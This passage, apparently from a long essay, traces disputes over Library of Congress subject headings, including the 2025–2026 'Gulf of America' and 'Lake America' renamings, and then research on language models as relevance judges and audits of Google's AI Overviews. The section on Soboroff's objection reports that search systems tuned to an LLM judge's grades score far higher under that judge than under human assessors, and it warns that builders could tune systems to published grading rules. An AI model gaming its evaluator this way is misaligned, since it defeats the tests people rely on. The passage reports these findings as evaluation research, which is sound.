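Librarians on the SACO mailing list replied with two counterexamples. One was "Great Migration, ca. 1914-ca. 1970", the heading for the movement of African Americans out of the South. It is a weaker counterexample than it looks because it names a single historical event and its wording gives no reason for the move. The other, "Amenity migration", covers people who move somewhere for its scenery or climate. It is a much better counterexample because it combines migration with a reason, which the Library had said no heading did.

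They also pointed out that H 204 tells staff to consider whether a heading reflects common usage and would help readers find things. The Supreme Court, the US Commission on Civil Rights and the Library itself all use "white flight". Even without a heading, a title search will find Kruse's book, but it will miss books on the same subject whose titles use other words.

The Library did not answer the mailing list or change its decision. Bailund and colleagues call the neutrality argument a smokescreen for discomfort with a term that accuses white people of racism. The words "particularly in this case" give this reading some support, since an objection to the pattern alone wouldn't need them. Still, "flight" attributes a motive to everyone who left, and a cautious cataloguer might have objected to that without wishing to protect white readers. The published reason is too short to settle whether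 Bailund and colleagues are right. But it was specific enough for the critics to check, and they needed only a catalogue search to show that part of it was wrong.

### Three hundred emails

A tentative list published in November 2024 included a proposal to change "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" to "Gender-critical feminism". Both terms refer to feminists who reject the view that trans women are women. Many of them call themselves gender-critical, and the case for the change was that the existing heading was a slur.

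Librarians organised against the proposal almost immediately. According to *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, a group from public and academic libraries published an open letter arguing that it did not meet the Library's requirements and violated the profession's code of ethics. The Library said it rejected the change because it had received more than 300 emails "demanding rejection of this proposal".

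A comment period can stop a change, at least when objectors know that the list exists and have colleagues to alert. But 300 emails are evidence that the objectors were organised, not of which term people use. The Library cited the size of the protest rather than the arguments in the open letter, which gives the other side a reason to send more emails next time.

The case is also awkward for reformers. Berman told cataloguers to find out what groups call themselves, yet most of the commenters here rejected the group's own name as a euphemism. They may well have been right, but they were evidently not following the rule "use the name people choose".

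Despite organised support, the Library rejected one proposal on that list, "Sexual minority high school students", saying that "at this time" it did not want to qualify headings for that age group by gender identity or sexual orientation. It suggested that libraries use terms from other vocabularies such as Homosaurus, which specialises in LGBTQ topics. Bailund and colleagues suspect the Library was deferring to the new administration. The timing fits, but the phrase "at this time" is weak evidence.

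### The Gulf of America and Mount McKinley

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and to change Denali, in Alaska, back to "Mount McKinley". The Library of Congress put the changes on a tentative list dated 13 February, with comments due by 18 February. Fox reports that the Library didn't tell anyone about the list until the morning of the deadline.

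In *Deadline today for comments for Library of Congress*, Lantrip (2025) sent Oregon librarians a colleague's protest to use as a model. Lantrip sent the message at 1:45 p.m. Oregon time, which was 4:45 p.m. in Washington, D.C.

The ALA's Subject Analysis Committee objected the same day, in a letter reposted on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse (2025). The committee argued that the changes were political and lacked literary warrant, since "Gulf of America" was less than a month old. It added that the Library had promised to consult Indigenous communities about headings that concern them, and that Indigenous Alaskans opposed the return to "McKinley".

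Its best point was about accuracy. Trump's order applied the new name only to the US continental shelf, as far as the maritime boundary with Mexico and Cuba, but the Library applied it to the whole gulf. Its list therefore placed the Bay of Campeche, on the Mexican coast, under "America, Gulf of". A three-week comment period is meant to catch this sort of mistake.

The Library made the changes anyway, on 14 March, according to Code4Lib's *On Searching for Library Standards that Align with Library Values* (2026). The head of its policy division said the Library defers to the US Board on Geographic Names, the federal body that standardises place names. The Library had already relied on this rule, which a page of its cataloguing advice gives as the reason for keeping "Burma" instead of "Myanmar".

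But the rule leaves cataloguers some discretion. Fox reports that Matthew Haugen, a cataloguer at Columbia University, checked the instruction sheet and found that it tells cataloguers to prefer the Board's decisions but also to consult other authorities. LCSH already departs from the Board by using "Great Britain" for the United Kingdom. Fox did not know whether anyone had told the Library to act, and called its haste "anticipatory obedience", meaning compliance before an order arrives.

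### Lake America

On 27 August 2026 Trump signed another order, renaming Lake Ontario "Lake America". Two days later the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA updates Lake Ontario to Lake America in official Geographic Names Server* (2026) announced that the federal database of foreign place names had the new name. Trade talks with Canada, which shares the lake, had collapsed the week before, according to the shipping news site gCaptain, and the United States had put tariffs of up to 50% on some Canadian goods.

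Berman, now 92, wrote to the Library the next day: "DON'T DO IT." Fox reports that the Library scheduled the change on 3 September and approved it on 11 September. This time it headed the list "published without comment period" and cited Public Law 242 of the 80th Congress, a 1947 act meant to standardise place names among federal departments.

The act is a reasonable ground for choosing the name but a poor one for skipping comments, since it was already 77 years old when the Library briefly accepted them in February 2025. Comments can catch errors and conflicts with other headings, as the Bay of Campeche shows, so they would be useful even if the Library argued that it is dishonest to ask for opinions on a question the law has settled.

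The old name remains as a cross-reference, so as with "Illegal aliens", the dispute is over which name the catalogue presents as the proper one. The new record lists 19 variants, including "Lake Ontario", "Lac des Iroquois" and "Skanadario".

The Library of Congress approved Lake America in eight days. It took comments on its ordinary September list until 21 September, ten days after that approval. An outside library's proposal to change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month" took a year; it was on the Library's list for May 2025, and the heading changed in May 2026.

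Part of the delay came from the Library's move to a new catalogue system in 2025, when it paused most SACO work. Its list for March 2025 was still open for comments that September. Its summary of decisions for February 2025 came out in April 2026, according to the ALA Core SAC Working Group's *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress* (2026). The migration doesn't explain why the presidential names could go to the front of the queue. Most likely, the Library feared what would happen if they waited.

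### The same lake on a map

Google and Apple were faster still. Phifer (2026) reported in *Apple joins Google in renaming Lake Ontario to "Lake America"* that Google Maps switched within days of the order, but only for users in the United States. Canadians still see "Lake Ontario", and everyone else sees "Lake Ontario (Lake America)". Google said it follows official government sources and that the federal names database had changed.

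Apple changed its label by 1 September, after Trump had reportedly asked it to. AppleInsider's *Apple Maps bring up Lake Ontario if you search for 'Lake America'* (2026) describes what looks like an intermediate stage, when a search for the new name led to the lake under its old one. Apple had in effect added a cross-reference without changing the heading. Quintet's *Apple Maps Just Relabeled Lake Ontario as Lake America* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple also kept the old name in Canada and showed both names elsewhere.

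Neither company held a comment period, but both treated Canadian readers better than the Library did. A digital map can show different names in different countries, whereas LCSH gives every library that uses it the same authorised heading. The atlas publisher Rand McNally (2026) found a solution for printed maps, which is to put the old name in parentheses below the new one where there is room.

MapQuest refused to make the change, and its app rose to first place among navigation apps in Apple's store. People who disliked the new label could protest by installing another app, but a library can't easily replace its subject headings.

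The Library could have chosen a different rule. The Canadian Press (2026) described a news agency that uses "Mount McKinley", because the mountain is entirely in the United States, but keeps "Gulf of Mexico", because the gulf is shared. The Library adopted the American name in all three cases.

### Keeping "Lake Ontario"

The day after the order, before the Library had acted, John Mark Ockerbloom explained on the blog Everybody's Libraries why he would not change the name in the Online Books Page, a catalogue he runs. He judged the heading by whether it helped people find things, treated them with respect, and kept libraries consistent with one another.

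"Lake America" failed on findability because hardly anyone would search for it. It failed on respect because it ignored the people who live around the lake, and because Trump had announced it to retaliate against Canada. The remaining criterion was standardisation, which Ockerbloom takes seriously. But his software already converts between local and standard headings, so he could keep the old name without breaking links to other libraries' catalogues. He also noted that holding back one revision is easier than most other departures from a standard.

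He would reconsider his refusal if people stopped calling it Lake Ontario in everyday speech, or if a proper consultation led to a new name. This is roughly the evidence that SACO asks for in an ordinary proposal.

Few libraries have a cataloguer who writes their own software. Many American libraries adopted the 2025 names by default, through records they import automatically. In a survey on a different cataloguing change, the ALA Core SAC Working Group found that 55% of libraries could not alter their public catalogue's indexes or display, or were not sure they could.

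On 25 September 2026 Library and Archives Canada told its staff to stop using the American heading, according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026). It added its own heading to the Canadian list, which other libraries can download free. The new heading has the same wording as the one the Library of Congress had dropped two weeks earlier.

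## 2023–2026: language models as judges of relevance

A cataloguer who objected to "Lake America" knew which record to leave unchanged. A relevance score has no equivalent record, but people still choose much of what produces it: the examples a model learns from, the wording of its instructions and the scale it grades on. The early library schemes built in a view of the reader through names, placement, defaults, granularity (how finely they divided a subject) and absences. Some of these have close counterparts inside a search model, but others have none.

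### Training pairs and clicks

A retriever learns from queries paired with documents that someone has treated as good answers. Some pairs come from paid graders and others from search logs, where engineers take a click as a sign that a result was useful. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes labels from logs as often noisy. People click on a page before they have read it, so a click may not mean the page was useful.

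The model also needs bad examples. Engineers commonly use documents paired with other queries, assuming without reading them that they don't answer this one. Soboroff notes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that in MS MARCO, a collection of web queries and passages that many researchers use for training, a person has confirmed only one relevant passage for each query. Other relevant passages can therefore end up among the bad examples.

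Absence is harsher here than in a catalogue, because training can push a document away from a query it answers if the two were never paired. If most people who type "heart attack" click on emergency instructions, that becomes the query's default meaning. Topics that people search for often supply more pairs, so the model can learn finer distinctions within them. Custer similarly subdivided a Dewey number once libraries held enough books, but in the model nobody names a class or decides where it belongs.

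### Placement without names

The vector that represents a query or document is called its embedding. Retrievers often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "heart attack" is (3, 4), a page of emergency instructions is (4, 3) and a patient's account of recovery is (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The instructions score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the patient's account scores 15/25 = 0.60, so the instructions rank first.

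These positions result from training, which typically minimises a contrastive loss:

*L* = −ln [ e^(*s*⁺/*T*) / (e^(*s*⁺/*T*) + Σ e^(*s*⁻/*T*)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the query's similarity to the document it is paired with, each *s*⁻ is its similarity to a bad example, and *T* is a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. If *T* is 0.1, the query is paired with the emergency instructions, and the patient's account is the bad example, the loss is about 0.03 and training changes very little. If someone swaps the two pages but changes nothing else, the loss is about 3.63, and training moves the patient's account towards the query and the instructions away from it.

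Embeddings therefore have a strong counterpart to placement but none to naming. No number in the vector stands for "patients' accounts", so a critic has no term to object to. The model gives every document a vector, even if its training data contained almost nothing on the subject, so no document is strictly absent. A badly placed document is rarely retrieved, which is harder to notice than a missing heading.

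The usual tests may not reveal bad placement either. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) labelled passages from two TREC collections by cosine similarity alone. The labels agreed poorly with those of NIST's assessors, yet ranking the competing search systems by either set of labels gave much the same order (Kendall's tau above 0.85).

### The reranker's instructions

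A reranker built on a large language model works from a written prompt. One widely used prompt, which Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, gives the model a query and a numbered list of passages. The model must order the passages by "their relevance to the search query" and return the order without explanation.

Relevance is the only category this prompt names, and it has no scope note to define it. The prompt doesn't specify whether a new page should rank above an old one, or a hospital's page above a patient's. Those choices depend on the model's defaults, much as Dewey's "Religious orders" meant Christian orders without using the word "Christian". Placement in a catalogue has only a weak counterpart here, which is a passage's position in one list for one query. Granularity has no counterpart, because the output is a ranking without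 classes. Absence depends on the previous step, since the reranker can't promote a passage that the retriever didn't find.

### A grading scale with scope notes

The LLM judge, a language model that grades documents in place of a human assessor, has the most catalogue-like text in the process. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used such judges alongside expert human graders for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. The grades also affect what the public sees, because Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranker on them and gained about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

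Bing's best prompt is private, but Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, published an open copy of the method. (The name is a recursive acronym for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor".) Its scale follows one that NIST gave its human assessors. For TREC's 2024 test, the organisers reworded it:

| Grade | Original UMBRELA prompt | TREC 2024 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | Nothing to do with the query |
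| 1 | Related, but doesn't answer it | Related, but has no part of an answer |
| 2 | Some answer, perhaps unclear or buried | Partial or complete answer, perhaps unclear or buried |
| 3 | Dedicated to the query, with the exact answer | Dedicated to the query, with a partial or complete answer |

The form resembles a cataloguing manual. There are four classes, which the original prompt calls categories, each with a short definition, so naming and granularity both have counterparts. The definitions matter as scope notes do, because their wording affects how a passage is graded. For example, a passage devoted to the query that answers only half of it fits grade 2 in the first version and grade 3 in the second.

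The prompt's wording also contains defaults. The model must consider how well a passage matches "a likely intent of the query", which is close to Haykin's instruction to use the heading that cataloguers presume the reader will seek. It must also measure the passage's trustworthiness, which the prompt doesn't define.

Absence appears as a gap in the scale. Higher grades go to passages that answer a question, so there is no obvious grade for a page that helps someone without answering one, and "heart attack" isn't a question. In the original prompt, whatever fits no other grade gets a 0. Placement is the weakest match, because the grades have no broader or narrower terms and a passage's grade for one query doesn't affect its grade for the next. The prompt also includes an instruction to give no reasons, so the model produces nothing like the Library of Congress's summaries of decisions.

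Google's manual for its human raters is much closer in size to a cataloguer's handbook. Thomas and colleagues put the edition they consulted in 2023 at more than 170 pages. Raters grade the quality of a page separately from how well it meets the searcher's need, and the standards are higher for pages about health or money than for most others. Critics can read and quote this policy, but the ratings are not public.

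Half of the prompts in the Microsoft experiments told the model that it was a "search quality rater", Google's term, as a shorthand for the manual and everything people had written about it. The shorthand works only if the model learned the manual's contents in training. On average, the phrase slightly reduced the model's agreement with TREC's assessors.

Microsoft had a kind of user warrant for its choice of prompt. It collected about 2.5 million pairs of results, in about ten languages, in which the person who made the search preferred one result to the other. It then looked for the prompt that best predicted those preferences. By this measure, the model was more accurate than crowd workers and slightly more accurate than Microsoft's own employees. But outsiders can't examine the evidence or propose different wording for the prompt.

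Microsoft's researchers could not explain why one wording of a prompt beat another. They wrote 42 paraphrases of their best prompt for TREC documents and measured each one's agreement with the assessors by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The results ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and a reader could not have told from the text which paraphrases would do well. *Knowledge without a Knower?* (2026), an article that draws on library classification theory, objects to treating classification as statistical optimisation because this overlooks the social and historical setting that gives knowledge its meaning. The objection applies here because an engineer can defend a prompt by its score, without having to defend what it means as a cataloguer must with a heading.

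UMBRELA's wording has spread well beyond the group that wrote it. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reused it unchanged with models from several developers, and other researchers use UMBRELA as the standard judge to compare their own against. Sharing the wording saves work and makes results comparable, as sharing LCSH does for libraries. It also lets one group's definition of a good answer affect many other people's experiments.

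### How far the judges agree with people

On five years of TREC data, Upadhyay and colleagues found that UMBRELA's kappa with the human assessors was only 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale. It rose to 0.42 to 0.50 when the grades were merged into relevant and not relevant. That is not much worse than the 0.52 that Thomas and colleagues calculated for two groups of trained assessors in an older experiment. The human grade isn't always better. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the stripes on the Thai flag, and the model gave it 0.

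The two sets of grades still ranked the search systems similarly, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.94. At TREC 2024, the queries were new and the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the rankings of 77 sets of results there and concluded that the model's judgments could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems. Having assessors edit the model's grades didn't bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones.

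Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked at the same data and disagreed. The tau of 0.89 over all systems was partly due to weak systems that any judge could identify. Among the 20 best systems it fell to 0.51, so people and the model disagreed about which system was better in roughly one pair out of four. Researchers trying to show that a new method beats the best existing ones need a judge that can reliably rank the top systems.

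The drop is real but hard to interpret. Systems near the top have similar scores, so two human assessors would probably also disagree more about them than about the whole field. Clarke and Dietz don't report how much more. People had also fully judged only 27 of the queries. Agichtein and colleagues later found the same weakness among top systems in every automatic method they compared, so it isn't unique to UMBRELA.

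Some of the disagreement arises because models grade more leniently than people. At TREC 2024, the assessors rejected an average of 172 of about 330 passages per query, while the model rejected 108. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* and found that the models graded 45% to 67% of passages above the human label and 5% to 12% below it. The models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an engineer couldn't find the errors by looking for low-confidence grades.

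In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models to highlight the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles that human assessors had already marked. Some models accepted too many articles as relevant, while larger and newer ones rejected too many. Even when a model correctly judged an article relevant, it often highlighted different text from the human assessor, especially if only a short passage in a long article was relevant.

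A personality written into the prompt also changes the grades. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, told five models to act as people who were high or low in each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Models playing a disagreeable person matched the human labels most consistently. With DeepSeek-v3, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection. Perhaps the disagreeable persona just makes a generous model grade more strictly. The gain is small, but a company that wanted stricter grades could get them by changing the persona, and nobody outside the company would know.

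### Soboroff's objection and the replies

Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, argues that better agreement wouldn't solve the main problem. A test scores each system against an answer key, so no system can score higher than the key. If a new system finds a good document that the key marks as irrelevant, it loses points. A test graded by a model can therefore never show that a system is better than the model. Soboroff adds that judging and retrieving are the same task, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model judged well enough to write the key, engineers would use it as the search engine.

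Clarke and Dietz report that Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo deliberately entered a system at TREC 2024 that ordered its results by a language model's relevance judgments. It ranked fifth according to UMBRELA and 28th according to the human assessors. Clarke and Dietz then simulated a contest in which every system used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results before UMBRELA judged them. Tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so UMBRELA put most of those pairs in the opposite order from the human assessors. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human assessors.

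This can happen without anyone cheating. In the simulation, reordering results by UMBRELA's grades also improved them by human standards, so an honest engineer has good reason to do it. The model's preferences then affect both the ranking and the test, so the test can no longer detect them. It is like asking the person who wrote a catalogue's headings whether the catalogue suits its readers.

Soboroff accepts that the ceiling argument also applies to human judges, since a person's answer key penalises a system that finds something the person missed. He prefers the human ceiling because search systems exist to serve people. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already given "LLMs are not people" as its main concern. This is a claim about who has the authority to define relevance, so no value of tau can refute it.

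*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* itself suggests that circularity matters less if the judge is too expensive to run as a search engine or has information that the search engine lacks. The first condition becomes harder to meet as models get cheaper. Thomas and colleagues make a better case, because their final standard is what searchers preferred, and they use the model only to apply it to more documents. Trained assessors also regrade a sample of the model's labels every week. This answers Soboroff's objection as long as Microsoft keeps collecting new preferences, but most academic tests have no source of them.

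Soboroff would also allow a judge trained on human judgments of the same queries. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) train a small model for each query on one assessor's labels, then use it to grade documents the assessor never read. With about 128 labels per query, this method compared systems more reliably than counting unread documents as irrelevant. It avoids having a model grade its own choices, but it deliberately preserves one person's reading of the query. If that person imagined the searcher as someone with chest pain, the classifier will keep marking pages meant for a recovering patient as irrelevant.

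Soboroff also co-wrote the TREC 2024 paper that found UMBRELA's judgments could replace manual ones. In it, he and his colleagues cite his argument as the contrary position and say they will "let empirical analyses have the last word".

### What model rankings favour

A model's unnamed preference starts to look like a category if the model consistently rates some kinds of documents as more relevant than others. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of a document and leaving the rest alone.

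Fang and colleagues tested whether a passage's date affects how language models rank it. They had seven models rerank the top 100 passages for each query, then added a false publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rank them again. The first-ranked passage was dated 1926, the second 1927, and so on, with the last dated 2025. After the second ranking, the average date of the top ten was between 0.8 and 4.8 years later, depending on the model and collection, and one passage moved 95 places. The dates generally changed larger models' rankings less.

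The test isolates the effect of the date line, because the passages are otherwise identical. But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into it would have made it newer. Some of the shift may therefore be ordinary instability, and Fang and colleagues don't describe a run with the same date on every passage, which would show how much. Their second experiment has a similar weakness. They took two passages that people had graded equally, dated the one the model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025, and found that the preference reversed in up to 25% of cases on average. Preferring newer pages is also sensible for some queries, such as heart attack treatment, though not for the history of bypass surgery.

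Length is another such feature. Yu and colleagues used a model to shorten passages and kept only the versions it labelled as unchanged in meaning. All four models used as judges consistently gave the shorter versions lower grades. A human check of the meaning would have made this more convincing, since a shortened passage can lose a detail that mattered to the query.

The best evidence on politics and demographics comes from social media posts, not search results. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose ten posts from 100, under six different instructions. The models saw only the text. On Twitter/X they over-represented left-leaning authors, although the pool had more right-leaning ones, and changing the instructions made little difference. But this finding relies on other language models, which inferred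 each author's politics from profiles and posts. Those models left more than a third of the authors unclassified, and the wording that reveals an author's politics may also be what gets a post chosen.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, removed that problem by using 10,000 posts from 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. The models still over-represented left-leaning authors, by 3.8 percentage points, but they also over-represented right-leaning authors, by 2.6 points, and under-represented centrists, by 4.9 points. The left lean found earlier therefore seems to be at least partly a preference for people with strong opinions.

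This design also separates three possible causes by giving the models first the text alone, then figures such as likes and followers, then the author's actual characteristics. Most of the inequality appeared with the text alone. Likes and followers generally increased it, and telling the models who the authors were added little. For example, authors over 65 gained 3.5 points, and nearly half of their posts were about news and social issues, which the models favoured, compared with 15% of posts by the youngest authors. Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the model.

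Hiding authors' identities would therefore not make such a ranking neutral. However, the experiment had no search query, and a specific question leaves a model less freedom than an instruction to pick ten posts. It also used GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, so the figures may not hold for current models. The mechanism still carries over to search, where a preference for a kind of text becomes a preference for the people who write it, even if nobody intended this.

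### Criteria that people can read

Researchers have tried two ways of making a judge's criteria open to inspection. The simpler one divides relevance into parts. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) have a model grade each passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria: exactness (how precisely it answers the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole subject of the query), coverage (how much of it deals with the subject), and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). A second prompt then combines the four grades into one. An alternative version adds up the grades instead, and a total of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0.

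Suppose, with invented grades, that the patient's account gets 1 for exactness and 3 for each of the other three criteria. The total is 10, so it gets the top grade, though under UMBRELA's wording it might get a 1 for not answering the query. A critic can object to specific choices, such as the equal weight given to background or the cutoff at 10. The method also improved the ranking of systems in Farzi and Dietz's tests, and it worked with a fairly small model. But the model still doesn't output reasons for any of the four grades, so a critic can't inspect how it reached them.

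Agichtein and colleagues remove the language model from the grading. For each query, the model writes three short Python programs, which then grade every passage. Each program checks four yes-or-no criteria from the official scale: whether the passage is on the subject, has some answer, has the exact answer and is dedicated to the query. A fixed formula turns the results into a grade, and the final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organisation's name and for a sentence that combines a word for founding with 1865 or 1878.

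With no human labels for the query, the programs agreed with NIST's assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current commercial model, on three collections of short passages. They did worse on two collections with longer documents and more detailed requests. With 16 human labels per query, they improved on all seven collections. Writing the programs cost 17 to 49 cents per query, after which grading was free.

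The programs' mistakes are unusually easy to explain. One query was for the definition of cold bridging, the loss of heat through gaps in a wall's insulation. A passage explained it clearly by comparing those parts of the wall to a bridge, and the assessor gave it a 2. The programs gave it 0 because they searched for the phrases "cold bridge", "heat bridge" and "thermal bridge", and the passage used none of them. A cataloguer would call that a missing cross-reference. Anyone who can read the program can find the line and add the missing words.

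Such repairs may fix only the errors they target. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the programs from known errors, and none improved the grades of other passages. A cross-reference in a catalogue has the same limitation but is still worth adding for the reader who needs it. The researchers didn't test how well people can read the programs, which typically run to about 70 lines of word lists and search patterns. They also warn that someone building a search system could tune it to the rules in a published program, much as Granka expected spammers to exploit a published ranking formula.

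The programs work because each is written for one query. A single program for all queries did much worse, so anyone building an answer engine with readable criteria would need to prepare them topic by topic, as cataloguers do. That is feasible for a test collection or a few thousand common health queries, but a search engine also receives many queries that nobody has typed before.

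## 2024–2026: what answer engines cite, omit and decline to answer

Laboratory tests of rerankers and judges use fixed collections of passages, which may not resemble what the public sees. To study answer engines themselves, researchers send them many queries and record when an answer appears and which pages it cites. Most of these audits cover Google, which puts its AI Overviews above the ordinary results by default.

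### Three pages in common

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent Google 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025. The largest group was 5,000 searches that real people had typed, and the rest included shopping queries, debate questions and "near me" searches. For each query, they saved the first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview if there was one, and an answer from Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search on.

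They compared the lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, the share of all the pages on two lists that appear on both:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap score runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine sources, so a score of 0.18 means roughly three in common.

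Chance explains only a little of this. When the researchers ran the same query twice, the two AI Overviews had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for two pages of ordinary results. AI Overviews were also more sensitive than ordinary results to trivial edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's".

For the same query, AI Overviews and Gemini were both less likely than ordinary search to cite popular websites or government and educational ones, and both cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular domains for 53% of queries in ordinary search, 40% in AI Overviews and 33% in Gemini. The individual pages cited varied between runs, but these patterns appeared across thousands of queries, and the pattern of citing less popular sites also held on a different type of device. Such consistent sorting would make an answer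 engine resemble a library classification scheme, though one without named classes.

Grossman and colleagues also looked at 1,000 debate questions, such as whether robots should serve in the military. Of the AI Overviews that appeared for them, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. This counts only opening words, and some overviews may have gone on to give both sides. A "yes" can also mean little. Most people would agree that immigration laws need reform but disagree about which reforms. Still, Gemini seldom opened this way, so Google could probably make its overviews more reticent.

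### Two audits disagree about credibility

The second large audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), ran 55,393 searches, including repeats, over 40 days in March and April 2026, using queries that Google listed as trending in the United States. It found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Google describes its overviews as backed by "top web results", so a user might expect to find the cited sites on that first page.

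Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of domains from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. The sites that AI Overviews cited from outside the first page of search results averaged 0.757, slightly higher than the 0.724 for cited sites that appeared on it. Cited sites averaged 0.732 overall, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page.

Grossman and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for, and checked the sources against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. They found that 11.4% of AI Overviews' sources had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 10.6% for ordinary search and 15.0% for Gemini. The gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search is under one percentage point, and the ratings covered only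 about half the sources.

The two audits differ in their queries, dates and measures of credibility, but the measure is probably not the main reason they disagree. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and AI Overviews still scored higher, although a score based on links between news sites showed no significant difference. Grossman and colleagues' focus on politicians alone doesn't explain the disagreement either, because AI Overviews also scored higher on Xu and colleagues' political queries.

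A better explanation is that the two teams counted the first page differently. Grossman and colleagues recorded about nine ordinary results per query. Xu and colleagues recorded about 32 links, half of them to social media and video sites, which lowered the average. When they counted only the first result, ordinary search scored 0.777 and AI Overviews 0.740. Ordinary search also led slightly for the first three and first five results, but AI Overviews led slightly for the first ten. Someone who opened only the top result would therefore have found slightly better sources in ordinary search than in the AI Overview, but someone who read far down the page would have found worse ones.

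### Whether the citations support the answer

An answer can cite a credible source that doesn't support it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each against the full text of the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked proper support: 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were points on which the cited pages conflicted. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described only a loop around it.

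The checking seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. But the researchers did not fetch pages from social media and video sites, so a claim that rested on a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If all such claims were sound, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated that share, because the cited pages had changed by the time anyone checked them. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Support was only weakly related to how credible the sources were, so citing more credible websites would not by itself fix the problem.

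In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. Google sometimes shows an AI Overview on the same page as a featured snippet, an extract from a single website that answers the question. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Although 97% of the overviews were relevant to the query, only 11% included any medical safeguards, a gap that a test of relevance alone would have missed.

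In 2024 Li and Sinnamon audited bias and authority in AI search engines. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, they found that the sources had a commercial and geographic slant, and that the tone of an answer tended to follow the tone of the question. The effect of tone would be dangerous for a pregnant woman who got a different answer by asking whether a medicine is "unsafe" rather than "safe". Hu and colleagues also tested for this effect in Google's AI Overviews and found no evidence of it. They compared queries on the same topic and of the same question type, which the earlier audit had not done. Li and Sinnamon may have picked up differences between topics, or AI Overviews may behave better than the products they tested.

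### Pages that a model wrote

An answer engine can also cite text that another language model produced. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they retrieved. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

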